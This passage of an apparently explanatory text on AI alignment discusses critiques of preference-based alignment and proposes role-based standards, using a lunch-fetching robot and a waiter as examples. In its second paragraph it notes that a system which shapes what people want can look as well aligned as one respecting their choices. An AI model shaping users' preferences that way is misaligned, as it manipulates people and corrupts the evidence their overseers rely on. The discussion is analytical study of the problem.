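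They also argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another, so it is a poor guide to new options unless we know the reason behind it. The student may like the Mexican truck because it is cheap, because it serves vegetarian food or because a friend works there. Each reason leads to a different prediction when a Thai truck arrives.

Preferences also change, partly because people adapt to what is available. If a robot brings the student Korean food every day, he may come to like it best, and his later choices would seem to confirm the robot's mistaken inference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that shapes what people want can look as well aligned as one that respects their choices.

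Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role rather than preferences, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which includes being open about its uncertainty, respecting the person's values and refusing to harm others.

This criticism applies much less to the tasks where goal inference is most useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can be appropriate in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. Fetching lunch and carrying tea are tasks of this kind. A goal state is also not meant to represent everything the person values.

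It may be possible to fix the preference-based approach without abandoning it. A system could aim for what the person would want if she were better informed, or include her concern for other people, much as ρ does for the robot and the cheese. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider both ideas partial solutions. If someone's values really change, neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. And a preference that depends on other people may reflect an oppressive custom.

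Even with standards, an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree. The standards of a good waiter rule out scalding a guest, but not taking a route that is 2 minutes faster with a 1% chance of a spill. The standards themselves also depend partly on preferences, because people will negotiate them based on what they want. But people can also support a standard for reasons they expect others to accept, even when it does not suit them.

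One lunch is weak evidence about what the student likes, so before its first trip, the robot could ask which truck he likes best, which he would accept instead, and how long he is willing to wait.
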